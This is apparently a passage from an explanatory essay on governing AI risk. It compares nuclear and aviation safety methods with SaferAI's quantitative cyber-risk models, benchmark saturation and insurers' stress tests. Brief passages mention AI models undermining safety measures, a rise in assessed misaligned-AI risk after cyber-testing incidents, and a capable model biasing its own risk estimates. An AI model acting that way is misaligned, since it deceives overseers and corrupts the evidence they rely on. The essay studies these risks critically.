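Some criticism of the nuclear comparison concerns a different part of nuclear policy: non-proliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) for the magazine AI Frontiers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had pointed to the main non-proliferation institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as an example for AI.

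Horowitz and Kahn see three differences:

- **Scope.** AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important geopolitical use of the technology is the bomb.
- **Inputs.** A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from others. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which smugglers have reportedly taken into China in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Anyone can copy a trained model.
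- **Strategic value.** Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, describes the agency's safeguards as a check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a clear line to watch. AI has no such line between civil and military work.

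These are good arguments against an IAEA for AI, but they concern weapons control, whereas SaferAI borrows from reactor safety. A developer doesn't need to control the world's supply of chips to test its own model or let in an auditor. Horowitz and Kahn also recommend as models some of the institutions that the borrowers admire, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards.

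Copying does matter for safety, however. A regulator can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Those users can also remove its safeguards, so a developer that releases a model this way can no longer promise to maintain a KCI threshold. It would have to show that the risk was tolerable without safeguards.

### Borrowing too loosely

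Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, want AI to follow the older methods more closely. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse developers of "safety revisionism". They argue that developers compare the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons, then replace the strict standards of the nuclear age with vague ones of their own. They are mainly concerned with the armed forces, which have begun to use general-purpose models in intelligence and targeting.

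Khlaaf and Myers West cite the example of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 10,000, roughly the level people accept in ordinary life. He also held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it, whereas AI companies now do both.

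Engineers often state such limits as "safety integrity levels". At the lowest of the four levels, a protective system may fail up to 1 time in 10 when it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 1 time in 10,000. An AI filter that stopped 95 percent of harmful requests would reach only the lowest level. Even that rating would overstate its protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the attacker would more likely than not get through within 14 attempts.

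Khlaaf and Myers West also think developers misuse the safety case, which is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone has already set. Google DeepMind's framework reversed the order by describing a target "set based on a safety case". Other safety arguments for AI rest on the claim that a model won't try to "undermine" safety measures, with no definition of the word and no limit on how likely such an attempt may be. Developers also test models for general abilities, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle.

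This is largely right as a criticism of the companies' documents, and SaferAI's low scores for their risk tolerances support it. But Khlaaf and Myers West make the older standards sound firmer than they were, since the NRC never made its core damage figure a licensing requirement. They acknowledge that agreeing on tolerances for AI could take years or decades, a long time to leave new models without any.

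Their requirement of a defined use works for a targeting system, because an army knows what the system is for. A public chatbot has no defined use, so nobody could write a safety case for it under this requirement. A government would have to ban the chatbot or let it operate without a safety case. They also regard dangerous capabilities as too speculative for safety engineering, although testing whether a model can break into a computer measures one such capability fairly directly.

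### What works without probabilities

Howell, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly distrust estimates of the unknown, but much of the older industries' risk management doesn't require them. Hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong and how, before anyone estimates how often. One version, fishbone analysis, works backward from a bad outcome, as fault trees do. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that finds fishbone analysis useful for AI because it can be used despite great uncertainty, though it is poor at handling interacting causes, such as competition between developers. Published lists of AI risks also help, but they can look more complete than they are.

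Safety standards also rank remedies in an order that requires no calculation. An engineer should first design the danger out, then add guards, and rely on warnings last. For AI, designing the danger out might mean removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but that it works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

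An audit depends more on access and independence than on probabilities. Many early "external" audits of AI had little independence, because the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Ziosi and colleagues list proposed remedies, including pooled funding, auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors also miss problems when they can only send a model questions and read its answers, but developers worry that deeper access could lead to leaks or theft.

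Aviation has long relied on incident reporting, which requires only that people report what went wrong. Existing AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they overrepresent incidents that attract publicity. Compulsory reporting would help even people who distrust forecasts, and over time it would supply some of the records that forecasters lack.

Whether a safety case needs a probability depends on what it claims. A developer could argue without one that a model cannot help with a certain attack. Some proposals would require a stronger argument that the chance of catastrophe is below a set limit. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology whose risks are numerous and hard to model, because a well-organised argument may create false confidence about dangers nobody has found.

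A developer can hardly avoid using probabilities when it compares a model's risk with a numerical tolerance, adds up the model's different risks or weighs them against its benefits. A developer that analysed every hazard it could think of, published its incidents and passed an independent audit would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough to release the model.

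## Can the risk from an AI model be put into numbers?

In its 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity testing, but readers can't tell from the two ratings whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. SaferAI wants developers to estimate such risks in numbers, and cites the work of nuclear engineers in the 1970s as a precedent.

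### A study of accidents that had never happened

Earlier estimates of the chance of a reactor disaster had varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts in 1957 and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year. In the 1960s, a contractor with very little operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff considered these estimates useless.

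In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to try again with fault trees and better data on component failures. One of its advisers wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Nearly 60 experts worked on the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which came out in 1975.

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the NRC set up an outside review. The agency's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". They also objected that the summary presented very low accident probabilities while ignoring how uncertain they were. The NRC disowned the summary in 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. The study had identified both as significant contributors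 to the risk of a meltdown, whereas regulators had concentrated on larger failures.

The accident restored the study's reputation, but it supported the study's ranking of dangers and not its totals. One accident is far too little evidence to confirm a probability. If every frequency in the study had been ten times too low, the totals would have been badly wrong, but small leaks would still have ranked above large ones.

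The Atomic Energy Commission had also wanted the study to convince the public that reactors were safe, which gave it little incentive to be frank about uncertainty. According to the NRC history, risk assessment became more useful once it no longer had to reassure the public and engineers could use it to make reactors safer. An AI company that estimates the risk of a model it hopes to sell is in much the same position as the commission was.

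### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025, SaferAI published its own first attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading intelligence service stealing secrets. For each scenario, the paper calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The numbers below are invented.

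| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $81 million |

The damage roughly quadruples, even though no factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimated all four factors by 50 percent would overestimate the damage fivefold.

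Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting into a network and spreading from one computer to others. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. As in an event tree, they estimate the probability of each step assuming that the previous step succeeded, and the attack fails if any step fails. The figures for a world without AI come from crime statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely.

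Working out how AI changes each factor is harder. The team looked at more than 20 tests of hacking ability and chose two as key risk indicators (KRIs). Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. An expert might have to estimate the chance that a certain kind of criminal group could take over an administrator's account at a small company with help from an AI model that can solve Cybench puzzles up to a certain difficulty.

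Neither test covers deceiving people, which is most of what a phishing gang does. For steps that involve deception, the estimators had to infer a model's ability from how well it solves hacking puzzles.

### What the estimates showed

SaferAI used human experts for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business by moderately skilled criminals. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to take part. For ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, which produced a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

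This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. At that rate, using people for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, which is a lot for a non-profit but trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Finding enough experts who understand both AI and cybercrime would probably be harder than paying them.

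In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage, partly because the language model simulating the experts predicted that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. But the model also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. So at least part of the apparent fall comes from how the model handled uncertainty.

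The ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, gives the best indication of how far to trust the simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70 percent lower gives a total about eleven times lower. Murray and colleagues found that the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

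The human experts aren't a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, adds that it is circular to use language models to estimate the danger of language models. A more capable model might recognise what its answers were for and bias them.

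The cyber models also leave out much of what SaferAI's framework needs. They model attackers as having unrestricted access to the AI, so they can't measure how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk, as a key control indicator (KCI) is meant to. And they don't estimate the chance of an especially bad year, which a risk tolerance has to limit.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions without further validation, but think they can help to set priorities. In the ransomware scenario, for example, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network. With the AI of late 2025, they fail more often at spreading. A company deciding where to spend its security budget could use that finding even if the damage figures were badly wrong. The finding is similar in kind to the Reactor Safety Study's warning about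 small leaks but, unlike that warning, has not yet been tested by an accident.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

In an online exchange with SaferAI's researchers, one critic doubted that multiplying a fixed set of factors adds much. The critic would instead describe the AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could consider everything they knew, including effects that the fixed factors leave out.

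If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, but if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. In the invented example above, AI raises the yearly damage from $20 million to $81 million. That would rise to $162 million if the profits attracted twice as many attackers, or fall to about $40 million if companies instead improved their defences enough to halve the chance of success. The critic also mentioned that attackers may run out of easy targets, governments may step in, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software.

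SaferAI's researchers agreed that fixed factors were probably the biggest weakness of their models for now. But experts had told them that narrow questions were easier to answer, and some studies from the 1980s and 1990s had found that breaking a question into parts gave better estimates. The researchers also worried that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different attack. And a total would not show which factor was responsible for the risk, so it would not help anyone decide what to fix.

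SaferAI had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but the critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. SaferAI replied that the experts might have interpreted the broad question in different ways. It conceded that averaging over those interpretations might be good, and that it had not tested this.

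The critic is right about the formula. SaferAI treats factors such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack as independent, which affects the answer a great deal. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to stay the same or double. If they vary independently, damage has a 1 in 16 chance of rising sixteenfold, and rises about fivefold on average. If they all double together or not at all, the chance of a sixteenfold rise is 1 in 2, and the average rise is 8.5-fold. Jackson and colleagues think an AI model's abilities tend to rise together, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But to account for this, someone would have to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is related, and ten factors form 45 pairs.

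*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a network of probabilities that covers the whole system, including defences, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a set threshold. That would capture more of these relationships. But standard networks of this kind can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent a cycle in which profits attract attackers and their success then leads to better defences.

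Direct estimates also have a problem, because nobody can check the reasoning behind them. The 1957 poll of nuclear experts was a direct estimate, so critics could examine only the answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same approach to AI on a larger scale, with 272 experts estimating how severe various harms will be over five years. It would help if experts explained their predictions, perhaps with explicit calculations, and the critic accepted that they should.

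SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare the results, but has lacked the time and money. The comparison seems well worth making because it could expose errors. If the same experts' direct estimate were ten times the product of their separate answers, either the formula would be missing something important or the experts would be inconsistent, and asking them about the difference would probably show which.

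### When a model passes the whole test

A KRI works only while its score can still rise. SaferAI chose Cybench partly because the AI models of 2025 were far from solving all of it, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing about 55 percent of the tasks. By April 2026 that was no longer true. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these scores on 35 of the 40 tasks:

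| Model | Cybench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but Cybench can't distinguish it from Opus 4.6. A risk estimate that depended only on Cybench would be the same for both, and for every later model with a perfect score, however dangerous. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough about the most capable models. All four models in the table would now reach the fictional threshold of 60 percent in SaferAI's 2025 framework.

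Harder tests postpone the problem, and Anthropic has since reported results on newer ones, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete reliably. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, task length would grow by about 30 percent in the eight weeks SaferAI needed to question its experts about one scenario.

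A new test also needs new estimates, because nobody knows in advance what a score of 40 percent on it means for a small company's chance of being hacked. SaferAI has good reason to keep trying to improve simulated experts, because they could supply those estimates quickly. It is also working on adding other evidence, such as incident records and exercises in which AI attacks realistic simulated networks.

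### Comparing the estimates with real attacks

SaferAI has not yet tested its cyber models against records of real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks, but applying a method doesn't show that its predictions are right. The paper does explain how records could show that a model is wrong, for example if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage stays flat.

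Smaller errors would be hard to detect. Victims often hide attacks, and estimates of the damage vary greatly between sources. Incident records also seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect it to get harder to compare attacks with and without AI as more criminals use it, because few attacks without AI will remain.

Experiments can test parts of a risk model. Researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare the difference in their success with the experts' prediction for that step. But nobody can run a realistic trial of an intelligence service attacking a foreign government, or test an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

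*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by starting with an assumed total of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime and dividing it among ten kinds of attack. The parts therefore add up to the total even if each is wrong. The paper, too, warns against using its numbers in release decisions without independent validation.

### Borrowing the insurers' estimates

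Carpenter and two co-authors propose that insurers estimate the cost of AI catastrophes as they already do for terrorist attacks. This could improve estimates of one of SaferAI's four factors, the damage per attack. Each year the US Treasury describes a terrorist attack that has never happened and requires all but the smallest insurers of such risks to estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

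Like a bank's stress test, the exercise assumes that the disaster has happened. The insurers estimate the loss but not the chance of the attack, and a risk tolerance requires both. The Treasury also settles some of the hardest questions for them. In the 2026 scenario, it specifies where the plane crashes and has the insurers assume that the cloud provider recovers within a week. With AI, the extent of the disaster might be the main unknown.

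Carpenter and co-authors acknowledge that AI catastrophes could spread much further than most terrorist attacks. But they reply that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in autumn 2001, and that an AI-assisted cyberattack would cause many losses insurers already know how to estimate. They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears. It could do this by showing that a feared attack would cause smaller losses than people think, but it couldn't show that the attack was unlikely, because the insurers would have to assume it had happened.

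### Several rough models instead of one

Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that the field would need several risk models. Jackson and colleagues are sympathetic critics, since four of the eleven work at SaferAI, but frank about the limits of current methods. Most models cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, so their totals are probably closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

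How much an underestimate matters depends on the decision. A minimum estimate may be enough for a company choosing which of two security measures prevents more damage. A regulator deciding whether an AI model's risk is below a tolerance needs a cautious upper estimate. If the risk model covers only half the risk and produces an estimate of 0.8 percent a year, the true figure is 1.6 percent, and a developer with a tolerance of 1 percent would wrongly pass.

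Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If the models give different estimates of the total risk but all rank the same safeguard first, a developer has a good reason to start with that safeguard. If the rankings also differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

Agreement between risk models is much weaker evidence that they are right when they share weaknesses, as banks' value-at-risk models did before 2008. Five AI risk models could agree closely and all be wrong if they all relied on Cybench and the same few experts, and assumed a fixed level of defence.
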